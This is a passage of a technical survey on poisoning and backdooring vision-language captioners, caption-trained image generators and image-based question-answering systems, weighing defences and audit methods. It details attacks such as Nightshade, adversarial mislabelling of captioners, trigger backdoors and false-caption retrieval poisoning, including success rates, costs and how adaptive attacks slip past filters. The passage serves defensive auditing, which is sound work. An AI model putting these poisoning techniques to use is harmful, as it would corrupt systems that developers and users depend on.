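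On two photograph collections, the trained model wrote the attacker's sentence for 94.6% and 97.6% of images with the noise. It also did so for 4.9% and 2.4% of clean images, which an operator would probably notice. The quality of its other captions fell only slightly. The study shows that such a backdoor is possible but provides little evidence about current risk, because the researchers poisoned 30% of the training pairs and attacked a small, old captioner.

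Recent attacks use less conspicuous triggers. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) uses ordinary visual concepts instead of added pixel patterns and tests captioning on BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. An unedited photograph could therefore set off the backdoor. In a test by Li, Xiao and colleagues, a concept-guided attack succeeded in 68.3% of cases without a defence and in none after TraceGuard filtered the data.

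### Defences during training

An operator who controls the training can make planted pairs less effective without identifying them. In every third pass through the data, Yang and colleagues' RoCLIP method replaces each image's caption with the most similar one from a changing pool of other captions. A correctly captioned photograph of an extinguisher usually gets another caption about an extinguisher. An extinguisher photograph falsely captioned as a bicycle is also likely to get one, which breaks the false association.

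RoCLIP's defence depends on the false association forming slowly. Clean pairs about the same subject reinforce each other, so the similarity between their images and captions rises faster early in training than it does for poisoned pairs. RoCLIP also crops, blurs and recolours the images and varies the words of the captions.

In a test with one million training pairs, RoCLIP reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% (15 of 16 chosen images) to 12.5% (2 of 16), and that of a patch backdoor from 78% to 0%. In a smaller test, training with RoCLIP took about 6% longer. The image and text changes alone reduced the backdoor's success rate from 42.3% to 0.33% in that test, so they may provide much of the protection.

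The effect on normal performance was mixed, though Yang and colleagues describe it as small. Accuracy improved when they trained a simple classifier on the embeddings, but fell from 9.6% to 6.6% when they used the model directly to classify images from ImageNet, a standard test collection. RoCLIP did much worse in one of the tests by Li, Xiao and colleagues, where it reduced an attack's success by 20.8 percentage points but normal performance by 59.0. TraceGuard reduced the same attack's success by 19.8 points and normal performance by only 0.5.

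*Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) uses a language model to list visible features that a caption implies, which for a bicycle might be wheels, pedals and handlebars. The model being trained learns to link image regions with these features and to pay less attention to regions that match none of them. Training also gives less weight to pairs that match poorly overall. A photograph of an extinguisher with a bicycle caption would therefore have little influence, as would a trigger patch that resembles none of the listed features.

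On MSCOCO photographs, a patch backdoor put the attacker's caption first in 90.7% of searches without a defence and in 0.9% with Semantic Shield. For two nearly invisible triggers, the rate fell from 100% to 0%. The defence usually made normal search only slightly less accurate. In the patch test, the share of searches with a correct caption in the top ten fell from 81.6% to 79.5%. The largest drop, on another collection, was from 68.1% to 62.1%.

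Ishmam and Thomas warn that the method may work less well on charts and other images without clear visual features. An attacker could also target the language model that the method relies on to read captions. They did not test the method on attacks such as Shadowcast, where the visible object does have the features that the caption implies.

RoCLIP and Semantic Shield protect contrastive training, but they don't address false pairs added later, when a model is trained to generate captions. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) presents a defence for this stage that requires no knowledge of the trigger. Tests of such defences can use attacks that are easier to defend against than real ones. The default attack in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025), for example, put a black square in the centre of 10% of the training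 images and gave all of them the same answer.

### What an auditor can do with the training data

An auditor with the data can search for pairs that stand out from the rest. Huang and colleagues train a model on the suspect data and then examine its embeddings. Images with the same trigger end up close together and far from clean images. If only 0.01% of the pairs are poisoned, a random batch of 1,024 seldom contains more than one, so the nearest neighbours of a poisoned image are clean and unusually distant. One of their scores for this is

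SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σₒ d(q)/d(o), over the k nearest neighbours o of q

where d(q) is the distance from q to its k-th nearest neighbour. If this distance is 0.9 for a suspicious image and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3. An ordinary image scores about 1.

With a ResNet-50 image encoder, SLOF ranked a patch-backdoored image above a clean one 99.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ViT-B/16, a newer type of encoder, the figure was 96.4%. It fell to 71.5% for a backdoor whose captions already named the target, although that attack succeeded only 19% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 for detection even if the final model will use another encoder.

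Scoring a dataset of a few million pairs took 15 minutes on four data-centre graphics processors, but the model had to be trained first, which took about 100 processor-hours. The researchers then removed the highest-scoring 10% of pairs from a poisoned dataset and trained a new model on the rest. Most attacks on the new model succeeded less than 1% of the time, and normal accuracy hardly changed. With 2.3 million pairs and a poisoning rate of 0.01%, this filtering discards 230,000 pairs to remove about 230 poisoned ones.

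Outliers can also arise without malicious intent. In CC3M, a widely used public dataset, Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption. Models trained on such data had learned the picture as an accidental backdoor. An auditor who finds a repeated association should trace its source before concluding that someone planted it.

TraceGuard, the filter that Li, Xiao and colleagues developed, doesn't require training a model on the suspect data. It computes embeddings with an existing CLIP model and ranks every pair on six measures. One of them compares a pair's caption with the captions of similar images:

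S(i) = (1/k) Σⱼ sim(cᵢ, cⱼ), over the k images j most similar to image i

Here cᵢ is the embedding of caption i, and k is 10. If the ten most similar images have captions about extinguishers but the pair's own caption mentions a bicycle, S(i) is low. Another measure compares the pair's nearest neighbours by image with its nearest neighbours by text. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, this measure alone flagged 90% of Shadowcast pairs.

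The other measures include how often a phrase recurs in the dataset and whether deleting it makes the caption more like those of similar images. These can expose a phrase inserted into otherwise true captions. TraceGuard looks for pairs that rank high on several combinations of measures, and it doesn't need the poisoning rate to determine how many to remove.

Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of poisoned pairs and 5.4% of clean ones. After training on the filtered data, the attack's success measure was 1% or lower in 13 configurations. But removing most of the poisoned pairs did not always stop an attack. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91.3% of them, and the attack succeeded 94.0% of the time. In a separate test of that attack, removing only the detected pairs left a success rate of 79.0%, while removing every poisoned pair reduced it to 1.6%.

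TraceGuard also missed BadCLIP++, a recent backdoor attack, at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%. Web-scale attacks may use far lower rates. An adaptive version of another backdoor reduced TraceGuard's recall to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. TraceGuard still removed 5% to 10% of the pairs from unpoisoned datasets, or 20% when the data came from mixed sources, so auditors can't tell from the number of pairs removed whether an attack took place.

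A detector's results can differ greatly between studies. Li, Xiao and colleagues also tested Detect-CLIP, apparently a version of the method by Huang and colleagues, and it found only 4.8% of patch-backdoored pairs. The encoder may explain part of the gap, since Huang and colleagues use one that has already learned the trigger from the suspect data. Before trusting any filter, an auditor should add harmless test pairs to a copy of the data at several low rates and measure how many the filter finds. Some of these pairs should have captions that fit the image.

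The auditor can then group the flagged pairs by phrase, source and neighbouring images. A group of bicycle photographs with embeddings close to those of fire extinguishers would suggest an attack like Shadowcast. The false captions may also come from another model that mislabelled deliberately altered images. If the computing budget allows, the auditor can train a small model with and without the suspicious group to test whether removing the group removes the false association.

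### What an auditor can do with the weights only

Without the training data, an auditor can search for a small pattern that makes the model respond to many different images in the same way. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces this approach to Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method. It solves roughly this problem:

minimise Σₓ loss( f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), y ) + λ|m|

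where f is the model, x a clean image, y the suspected target output and Δ the candidate pattern. The mask m sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, and λ controls the penalty for using a large area. If a small patch turns almost every image into a "bicycle", the model may have a backdoor.

Huang and colleagues used an adapted version to look for the accidental birthday-cake backdoor. They recovered a pattern from their own model that worked on 92.4% of test images, and one from a publicly released OpenCLIP model that worked on 98.9%. This shows that the search can find a real learned association in a finished model, but finding one does not prove that someone planted it maliciously.

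*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AMDET, a method that searches CLIP-type text encoders for trigger words. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger draws so much attention that the embeddings of all the words in a sentence become very similar. AMDET searches for an artificial word embedding that has this effect, and also compares the encoder with an earlier version that the auditor assumes is clean.

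AMDET took about five and a half minutes per model. In a test on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models, it averaged 88.9% recall and 91.9% precision. An adaptive attack hardly reduced its recall. However, AMDET also found backdoor-like behaviour in OpenAI's original CLIP, where nobody had planted any, and needed a further test to screen out such cases.

Half of the models in that test had backdoors. For ordinary CLIP models, the published recall and precision imply that AMDET wrongly flagged about 13% of clean models. At that rate, if one downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 6% of AMDET's flags would be correct. A flag is a reason to test the model further or obtain it from another source.

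These methods don't cover captioners well. AMDET looks for trigger words, while an attack on captions usually has its trigger in the image. Scanning the image encoder can also miss a backdoor, since several of the attacks above train only the adaptor and leave the encoder unchanged. Searching the whole captioner would include the adaptor, but a captioner has no short list of possible outputs, so the auditor needs some idea of the false phrase. They can start with the errors that would matter most, such as "empty bracket" for an extinguisher store.

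### What an auditor can do with an API only

An auditor with only API access can easily find some planted associations by submitting images and comparing the captions. Shadowcast needs no trigger at test time, so the false description appears on ordinary photographs of the targeted subject. If a captioner misidentifies extinguishers 80% of the time, testing ten varied photographs of them will almost certainly reveal the error. The auditor should test every object and condition that matters to the system, and compare the results with those from another supplier's captioner in case the subject is just hard to identify.

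Backdoors with triggers are much harder to find. The survey describes STRIP, a 2019 method that makes strong changes to a suspicious input and checks whether the output stays the same. An auditor could blend an image with several unrelated photographs and caption each mixture. The captions should normally change with the scene, so if "empty bracket" appears every time, a trigger may be causing it.

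Run-time checks usually flag captions that change after a slight blur, which can indicate an adversarial perturbation. A caption that stays the same after drastic changes to the image can indicate a backdoor, so a stability score with a single threshold would miss one of the two attacks. The blending test may also fail if the trigger is an ordinary object that the other photographs hide, or if the backdoor adds only a short phrase to a caption that otherwise changes normally.

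*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), which presents a programmable backdoor in VLMs, suggests comparing results from several image encoders. An auditor with only API access can come closest to this by sending the same image to independently trained captioners. Agreement between the captioners is weak reassurance if they were trained on the same public data, as the birthday-cake pictures show.

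The auditor also has to submit an image that contains the backdoor's trigger. If the trigger is a blue sticker that appears in one of every 10,000 photographs, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it. Testing the same photographs with and without common stickers, logos and coloured patches raises the chance of finding the trigger, but no practical number of tests can rule out a trigger that the auditor has not thought of.

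## Protecting image generators trained on machine-written captions

An image generator produces a picture from a written prompt. It learns from images paired with captions, and most developers now have a vision-language model write the captions. If an attacker alters photographs so that that model misdescribes them, it adds false pairs to the training data. In the main study of this attack, 125 altered images per subject made a generator fail to draw the requested subject 95% of the time. One filter removed all of these images, but only 6% of those from an adaptive attack.

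### How developers caption training images

Wu and colleagues studied the documentation of 13 generators released between October 2022 and October 2024. They found nothing concrete about the training images or captions of three: SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX. Nine of the other ten were trained on images from the internet. The two oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, were trained on the captions that came with the images. In 2023 OpenAI reported that machine-written captions had significantly improved DALL-E 3, and every later generator with documented captions used them too. OpenAI and Google used their own captioners, but the developers of the other six generators used public ones, so an attacker could compute perturbations using the same captioner.

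The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes captioning with large vision-language models as the industry standard. Recent open projects still use public captioners. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) captioned 168 million images with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. In *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) captioned about 100 million with Qwen3-VL-4B, a smaller model from the same family, because closed models would have cost too much. Zeng and colleagues point out that many leading developers publish a generator's weights but not its training data. An outside auditor therefore often can't tell which captioner a developer used.

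Some captioning pipelines also copy words from the image. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes one that runs text recognition on each image and gives the result to the captioner. This helps the generator learn to draw legible text, but it can also copy false words in a photograph directly into the caption.

### Why re-captioning removes some false pairs and creates others

Suppose an attacker wants a generator to draw fire extinguishers when people ask for bicycles. The table shows three ways to attempt this and what happens when the developer has a model write new captions.

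| Method | What the photograph shows | New caption | Effect on the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alt text | An extinguisher | "Fire extinguisher" | None, because the captioner corrects the error |
| Nightshade | A bicycle, with altered pixels | "Bicycle" | It learns extinguisher-like features for "bicycle" |
| Adversarial mislabelling | An extinguisher, with altered pixels | "Bicycle" | It learns to draw an extinguisher for "bicycle" |

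Machine-written captions protect against false alt text only if they replace it, and some pipelines keep part of it. The Nucleus AI Team (2026), in *Nucleus-Image*, used a CLIP-based measure to score how well each web caption matched its image. The team kept captions that scored above 0.65 and replaced those below 0.30. For scores in between, a captioner improved the old text using the image. (Ordinary CLIP similarities seldom exceed 0.4, so these scores are probably on a different scale.) A false caption with a high enough score could therefore survive or influence the new one. The team tagged each caption with its origin, so an auditor can pick out those from the web.

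*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding et al., 2023) introduced an attack that needs no false caption. The attack perturbs photographs of one subject so that the generator's own image encoder produces features typical of another. For example, a perturbed photograph of a bicycle still looks like a bicycle to a person, and its caption is true, but a generator trained on such photographs learns to connect the word "bicycle" with the features of a fire extinguisher.

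Nightshade needs few images because each subject makes up only a small part of a training set. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million image-caption pairs, more than 92% of subjects each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions. When Shan and colleagues continued training SDXL on 100,000 ordinary pairs and 100 altered images, the generator failed to draw the chosen subject 85% of the time. It also failed 76% of the time on the most closely related subjects, so rewording a prompt would not have avoided the problem.

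Re-captioning gave little protection against the attack. Shan and colleagues had BLIP, an older captioner, write new captions for every image, and the attack's success rate fell by less than six percentage points. BLIP often named the true subject or something related to it, so the new captions matched the photographs, but the altered pixels remained. The researchers think a perturbation aimed at the generator has little effect on the captioner because the generator's encoder learns to reconstruct fine detail, while captioners rely more on an image's general content.

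Results from Shan and colleagues suggest that Nightshade images made for one generator can also affect others. With 200 altered images, the attack succeeded 72% to 90% of the time when the attacker and the developer used different generators. This is evidence against Wu and colleagues' argument that such images are likely to have little effect on other generators.

Operators can look for Nightshade's perturbation directly. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that learns to recognize the perturbation from public examples, then detects and removes it. The University of Cambridge reports that the tool detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy. LightShed depends on examples of known techniques, so it may miss new techniques.

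In adversarial mislabelling, the attack by Wu and colleagues, the attacker perturbs images to fool the captioner. The attacker uses feature matching to make the captioner describe a photograph of an extinguisher as a bicycle, and the pipeline stores that caption with the photograph. The attacker needs no knowledge of the generator, and the same images can affect every generator whose developer uses that captioner.

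Altered images may come from artists trying to protect their work rather than from someone who wants to sabotage a model. Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a way for artists to discourage developers from training on their work without permission. People downloaded the app 250,000 times in its first five days. Wu and colleagues published the code for their main attack and planned a similar tool for artists. Operators who find such images should therefore also check whether they had permission to use them.

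### Measuring the two stages of the attack

Wu and colleagues measured separately how often the captioner wrote the false caption and how often the generator later failed. They counted an image as mislabelled if its caption met three conditions:

1. The caption does not name the real subject, such as "extinguisher".
2. It names the attacker's subject, such as "bicycle".
3. Its CLIP similarity is higher with the attacker's target photograph than with the original photograph.

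The first two conditions require nouns to match exactly. A caption that said "bike" would fail the second, so the mislabelling rate may undercount successful attacks.

For the mislabelled images, the researchers also measured how closely the false caption fitted the target photograph. Their alignment rate is the average of

sim(target, caption of altered image) / sim(target, caption of target)

where sim is CLIP similarity. Suppose the captioner's description of the bicycle photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with that photograph, and its description of the altered extinguisher photograph has a similarity of 0.27 with it. The ratio is 0.27/0.30, or 0.90. The attack averaged 0.90 to 0.97 across the captioners and image collections, so the false captions described the target almost as well as genuine ones did.

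To measure the effect on the generator, they prompted it for the subject under attack and had CLIP assign each resulting picture to one of 100 subjects:

poison success rate = 1 − share of pictures that CLIP assigns to the requested subject

If a generator is asked for a bicycle, a picture of an extinguisher, a dog or a shapeless blur counts towards this rate. The rate therefore measures how often the generator fails, not how often it draws the attacker's chosen subject, although Wu and colleagues observed that the pictures often did show that subject. Unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a rate of 9%, which is the baseline for the results below.

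### Results by captioner, generator and number of images

The researchers tested three public captioners on two collections of more than 500,000 images each. They used a perturbation budget of 16 and attacked 25 subjects at a time. To measure the effect on a generator, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 125 mislabelled images per subject.

| Captioner | Mislabelled, LAION Aesthetics | Mislabelled, Photo-Concept-Bucket | Poison success, LAION Aesthetics | Poison success, Photo-Concept-Bucket |
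|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73% | 89% | 92% | 90% |
| BLIP-3 | 71% | 93% | 92% | 98% |
| CogVLM | 72% | 91% | 88% | 95% |

The attack misled the captioners more often on Photo-Concept-Bucket, possibly because a perturbation is easier to hide in its detailed photographs than in pictures of single objects on plain backgrounds.

Changing the captioning instruction made almost no difference. Wu and colleagues tried five instructions on CogVLM, including one that asked for an accurate caption without speculation, and the alignment rate stayed between 0.94 and 0.98. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) describes a pipeline that similarly tells the captioner not to imagine or hint at anything absent from the image. Such wording may reduce ordinary hallucinations, but it cannot correct an altered perception of the image.

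The same CogVLM captions damaged other generators just as much, with poison success rates of 94% on SDXL and 99% on FLUX. When the researchers paired unaltered photographs with false captions by hand, the success rates were 85% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 93% on SDXL and 100% on FLUX. The altered pixels may make each false pair slightly more harmful to some generators, but the false captions seem to cause most of the damage.

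The researchers also varied the number of mislabelled images per subject for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Mislabelled images per subject | Poison success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

The paper's text describes the result for 25 images as above 60%, but its table gives 58%.

These numbers of images are small, but 125 images for each of 25 subjects add up to 3,125, a quarter of the 12,500 pairs in the fine-tuning set. An attacker would rarely control that much of a large collection. The researchers also counted only images that the captioner had already mislabelled. CogVLM mislabelled 91% of altered images, so an attacker would need to add about 137 per subject to get 125 false pairs.

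In one experiment with a smaller share of mislabelled images, Wu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs. The data included 500 mislabelled images for each of 25 subjects, or 2.5% of the total, and the poison success rate was 97%. Training took ten days, so they ran the experiment only once.

An attacker probably needs many more false pairs to manipulate a generator trained on a much larger dataset. When Shan and colleagues trained a generator from scratch with ordinary false captions, they needed 1,000 false pairs per subject to reach a success rate of 92%, and each subject had an average of 2,260 correct pairs. A subject that appears in 0.04% of 168 million images has about 67,000 correct pairs, so at the same ratio an attacker would need nearly 30,000 false ones. This is only a rough extrapolation from a model trained on one million pairs. Generators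 are more vulnerable when they are fine-tuned on a small new collection, because a few hundred images can make up a large share of the new data.

No independent team appears to have repeated the main experiment. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, used the attack as a comparison in tests of LoRA plugins, which are small add-ons that customise a generator. Ten of their 50 training images were poisoned, and the attack succeeded in 0% to 7.4% of cases. However, their goal was to make certain words produce a brand logo, a phishing link or prohibited content, and they used very few poisoned images. The low rates suggest that the attack doesn't work well on small plugins, but they neither confirm nor contradict the results of Wu and colleagues.

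### Commercial captioners and the 73% figure

A perturbation computed on one captioner misled other captioners less than 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues then computed perturbations on eight public image encoders together. This transfer attack misled BLIP-3 in 81% of cases, LLaVA in 73% and CogVLM in 19%.

On commercial services, the attack misled Microsoft's captioner in 42% of cases and Google's in 45%. The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the altered images that had misled each service, paired with their false captions. The poison success rate was 82% with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. The paper's summary gives a success rate of over 73% against commercial captioners, but that figure describes the effect on the generator. An auditor who wants to know how often the captioner fails should use the 42% and 45% figures.

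An attacker could realistically select successful images in advance, because anyone can submit images to these services. The researchers used about five queries per image. To obtain 125 successes, an attacker would have to test about 300 images on Microsoft's service or 280 on Google's. At the prices Wu and colleagues quote, the queries would cost about $0.90 and $2.10 respectively, excluding the computing needed to make the images. The attacker would also be hard to notice, because existing detection methods look for thousands of queries per image.

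The tests used the services available in 2024. In August 2026, the newer attack by Jia and colleagues succeeded in about two-thirds of cases on then-current commercial models, though success was counted differently. Better captioners have therefore not removed the danger, although nobody seems to have trained a generator on captions from that attack.

### Transforming images before captioning

A developer can compress or blur a copy of each image, caption the copy and store the caption with the original. Wu and colleagues tested this with CogVLM, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the four pairs of subjects on which the attack had worked best.

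| Change before captioning | Mislabelled, basic attack | Poison success, basic attack | Mislabelled, adaptive attack | Poison success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% | 89% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 9% | 42% | 76% |
| Random noise | 26% | 58% | 63% | 86% |

Compression stopped the basic attack completely but was the least effective of the three against the adaptive attack. The noise results show why a developer has to remove nearly all the false captions. Noise left about 33 of the 125 images (26%) mislabelled, and the generator still failed 58% of the time, the same rate that 25 mislabelled images produced in the earlier test.

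### Filtering the pairs before training

Wu and colleagues next tried to remove the mislabelled pairs after captioning, again using the four pairs of subjects. They set each filter so that it also removed 5% of clean pairs. The table shows how many of 125 mislabelled images remain after each filter. It also gives a rough estimate of the poison success rate for that number, based on the earlier test with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

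| Filter | Mislabelled images removed | Left out of 125 | Estimated poison success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | 6% | About 117 | 89% to 95% |
| Caption quality | 1% | About 124 | About 95% |
| Training loss | 45% | About 69 | 82% to 87% |
| Image-caption alignment | 100% | 0 | About 9% |
| Image-caption alignment, adaptive attack | 6% | About 117 | 89% to 95% |
| Image-caption alignment, transfer attack | 13% | About 109 | 89% to 95% |

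The image-quality filter uses a model to predict how good a picture looks. It fails because altered photographs look almost as good as the originals, even at twice the usual perturbation budget. The caption-quality filter compares each caption's wording with that of good captions, and captions of altered images are just as fluent and about as long.

The loss filter removes pairs that a clean generator fits poorly. A picture of an extinguisher captioned as a bicycle produces a high loss, but so does an unusual picture with a correct caption. The 5% of clean pairs that the filter removes may therefore include many of the rare examples that a developer most wants the generator to learn.

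The alignment filter measures the CLIP similarity between each image and its caption. It caught every image from the basic attack, but Fares and colleagues found that this comparison was barely better than guessing. The choice of encoder probably explains the apparent conflict. Wu and colleagues computed the basic perturbation on CogVLM's encoder alone, so a separate CLIP model probably still recognised the extinguisher and gave the bicycle caption a low score. The filter caught only 13% of the images from the transfer attack, which used several CLIP encoders.

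The adaptive attack required the attacker to know exactly which filter the developer used. The transfer attack was not designed to pass the filter, but it passed almost as often. Keeping the filter's encoder secret is therefore weak protection if an attacker can compute perturbations on many public encoders at once.

Filtering also works poorly against Nightshade. In tests by Shan and colleagues, an alignment filter and a loss filter each caught 47% of the altered images while removing 10% of clean pairs. That left 159 of 300 altered images, and the attack's success rate fell by less than five percentage points. Looking for subjects that suddenly become more common did not help either. When the researchers drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from the same dataset, more than 19% of subjects differed in frequency by over 30%, a larger change than adding 300 altered images usually caused.

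False positives also waste a lot of usable data at scale. A filter that removes 5% of clean pairs would discard 8.4 million from a collection of 168 million.

Many pipelines already have filters, but they aren't designed to detect perturbations. For example, Chandrasegaran and colleagues removed duplicates and images with extreme sizes, poor quality or unsafe content. They used Qwen3-VL-4B both to judge quality and safety and to write the captions, so a perturbation that misleads the captioner might affect the filters too. A developer can reduce that risk by using unrelated models for captioning and filtering.

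### Purification and multiple captioners

Wu and colleagues also tested two defences that need more computation. DiffPure, a diffusion purification method, adds random noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it. The model rebuilds the picture from what it has learned about ordinary images, which usually destroys the perturbation along with the noise. The other defence uses several captioners to describe every image and then chooses one of the captions, as Nvidia did for its SANA generator. The table shows the results against the adaptive attack.

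| Defence | Mislabelled | Poison success rate | Effect on clean images | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 1.7% | Not reported | Average CLIP similarity fell from 0.31 to 0.24 | More than 26 days for 50,000 images on one graphics card |
| Three captioners, best CLIP score | 99% | 84% | Little, judging by the generator's normal failure rate | Three captions per image |
| Three captioners, more random choice | 38% | 60% | Little, judging by the generator's normal failure rate | Three captions per image |

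DiffPure left only about two mislabelled images out of 125, far fewer than the 25 that produced a poison success rate of 58%. But it also removed details that the captioner needed. Developers often discard image-caption pairs with a CLIP similarity below 0.2, which would have removed more than a quarter of the dataset after purification. A generator trained on purified clean images produced poor pictures, and it left out the birds when asked for two small birds on rocks by the sea. The researchers used the DiffPure model with its original settings, so a purifier adapted to the training images might preserve more detail.

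DiffPure took about 45 seconds per image on an NVIDIA TITAN RTX, an older card. At that speed, 100 million images would take one card about 140 years. By contrast, Chandrasegaran and colleagues captioned their whole collection in about 1,500 hours of computing on H100 processors, or roughly 0.05 seconds per image. Even if an H100 ran DiffPure ten times as fast as the older card, purification would take about 80 times as much computing time as captioning. Purification may be practical for a few thousand suspicious images, but not for a whole web-scale collection.

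Using three captioners takes far fewer resources but protects much less. Choosing the caption with the highest CLIP similarity made the captioning stage more vulnerable, because the adaptive attack raised the false caption's score. The pipeline then chose a false caption for 99% of the altered images. Choosing more randomly reduced this to 38%, close to the one-third expected if the attack had misled only one of the three captioners. The generator still failed 60% of the time.

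A better use of several captioners may be to compare their captions and set aside images on which they disagree about the main subject. Wu and colleagues did not test this, but their transfer results suggest it could help. The transfer attack misled CogVLM only 19% of the time, so at most 19% of the altered images can have misled all three captioners. Most of the others would have produced at least one false caption that conflicted with a correct one. An attacker who knew all three captioners could probably mislead them all more often. Captioners also disagree about some clean images, so the operator would have to measure how many of these the comparison sets aside.

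### Testing the generator itself

Since no filter reliably removes false pairs, an operator should also test the generator before releasing it. The operator can measure the poison success rate by generating ten pictures of each important subject and having a classifier or a person name what they show, then compare the results with those of the previous version.

The figures for Stable Diffusion 2.1 suggest how well this might work. A clean model fails 9% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained on 25 mislabelled images per subject. If every subject failed at these average rates, flagging those with at least four wrong pictures out of ten would catch about 93% of the poisoned subjects and wrongly flag about 1% of the clean ones. Real subjects vary more, and some are hard to draw for reasons unrelated to poisoning, which is why the comparison with an earlier version matters. The operator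 can check any flagged subject by generating more pictures.

The operator should also test related subjects, because poisoning one word can damage the results for related words. Further training on clean data may not repair a poisoned subject quickly. Shan and colleagues poisoned a generator with 500 Nightshade images, then trained it on 200,000 more clean pairs, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

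## Auditing search and question answering over captioned images

A system that answers questions from a store of captioned images can fail in two places. The search may return a false entry, and the model that writes the answer may repeat the false information. In tests from 2026, one false caption on an unaltered image produced the attacker's answer in 24% to 92% of cases, and one edited photograph with a harmless caption did so in 40% to 65%. A false entry can affect answers as soon as the system indexes it, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until a model is trained on it.

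### Three ways to search for an image

A search system can compare a question with the stored captions, with the images themselves, or with both:

caption score = sim( T(q), T(c) )

image score = sim( T(q), V(x) )

mixed score = α × image score + (1 − α) × caption score

Here q is the question, c is a caption and x is an image. T is a text encoder, and V is the matching image encoder, as in CLIP. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the image counts. The system ranks all entries by score and passes the top few to the answering model.

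This example uses the tenant's earlier question about when somebody last inspected the extinguisher by the grey door. The true entry is the original photograph with its correct caption. An attacker has added a photograph of a similar extinguisher with the caption "Extinguisher by the grey door, last inspected November 2026". The false caption is closer to the question than the true one because the attacker wrote it with that question in mind. The scores in this table are invented.

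| Entry | Image score | Caption score | Mixed score, α = 0.5 | Mixed score, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.500 | 0.340 |
| False | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.565 | 0.337 |

The false entry outranks the true one at equal weights and narrowly loses when the image counts for 90% of the score. The two tie at an image weight of about 88%, because the false entry's caption scores 0.15 higher and the true entry's image scores only 0.02 higher.

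Even with equal weights, captions often influence the ranking more than images do because their scores vary more from entry to entry. CLIP similarities between images and texts seldom exceed 0.4, while two similar sentences can score much higher. A system can correct for this by dividing each type of score by its usual spread. If image scores for this question typically vary by 0.03 and caption scores by 0.15, the true entry's image lead becomes 0.67 and the other entry's caption lead becomes 1, so the true entry wins once the image weight exceeds 60%. An auditor needs to know whether the system rescales its scores before interpreting the weight.

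Searching images directly may also give better results than searching their descriptions. *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Modern Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Lumer, Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) tested two systems on 40 questions about a company's earnings calls and slides. One searched GPT-5's descriptions of the slides, and the other searched image embeddings of the slides. Mean average precision, which measures how high the relevant results rank, was 13 percentage points higher with the image embeddings. The systems also used different embedding models, so the descriptions may not explain the whole gap.

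*UNIDOC-BENCH* (2025) found that searching page images returned more of the relevant material than searching text, but also more irrelevant material. Combining the two improved both measures. Many operators therefore have a good reason to keep using captions in search. Giving images more weight also gives more influence to whoever supplies them, which helps only if those people are more trustworthy than the caption writers.

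### False captions on unaltered images

In March 2026, Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, introduced MM-MEPA, an attack that changes only the text stored with an image. It could come from anyone who can edit product listings, archive captions or tags, even if the images themselves are locked. The attacker looks for a caption c that contains a false answer and solves

maximise sim( T(q), T(c) ), subject to sim( V(x), T(c) ) ≥ τ

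The first part brings the caption close to an expected question, so that the search returns it. The condition keeps the caption's similarity to the image above a threshold τ. An operator would use the same comparison to find captions that don't fit their images, so a successful caption is likely to pass that check.

In one of their examples, the question is what style of earrings a singer is wearing in a photograph. The false caption describes them as studs and the other captions don't mention earrings, so the false one looks like the best match and the model repeats the error. True captions are at a disadvantage whenever a user asks about a detail they leave out.

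Edemacu and Shokri tested the attack on 230 questions from MultimodalQA and 2,511 from WebQA, two public sets of questions about images and text. They added one false caption per question. The search returned one entry for each MultimodalQA question and two for each WebQA question, and the answering model received both the images and their captions. The table shows the results with four retrievers and BLIP-2 as the answering model.

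| Questions and retriever | Right evidence found, before attack | Right evidence found, under attack | False caption found | Correct answers, before and under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, CLIP | 96.5% | 57.4% | 40.4% | 44.8%, 31.3% | 50.0% |
| MultimodalQA, FLAVA | 69.1% | 44.3% | 38.3% | 37.8%, 26.1% | 48.0% |
| MultimodalQA, OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 44.8%, 29.1% | 53.0% |
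| MultimodalQA, SigLIP | 15.2% | 1.3% | 86.5% | 29.1%, 7.4% | 91.6% |
| WebQA, CLIP | 66.1% | 52.8% | 89.1% | 36.0%, 5.8% | 64.5% |
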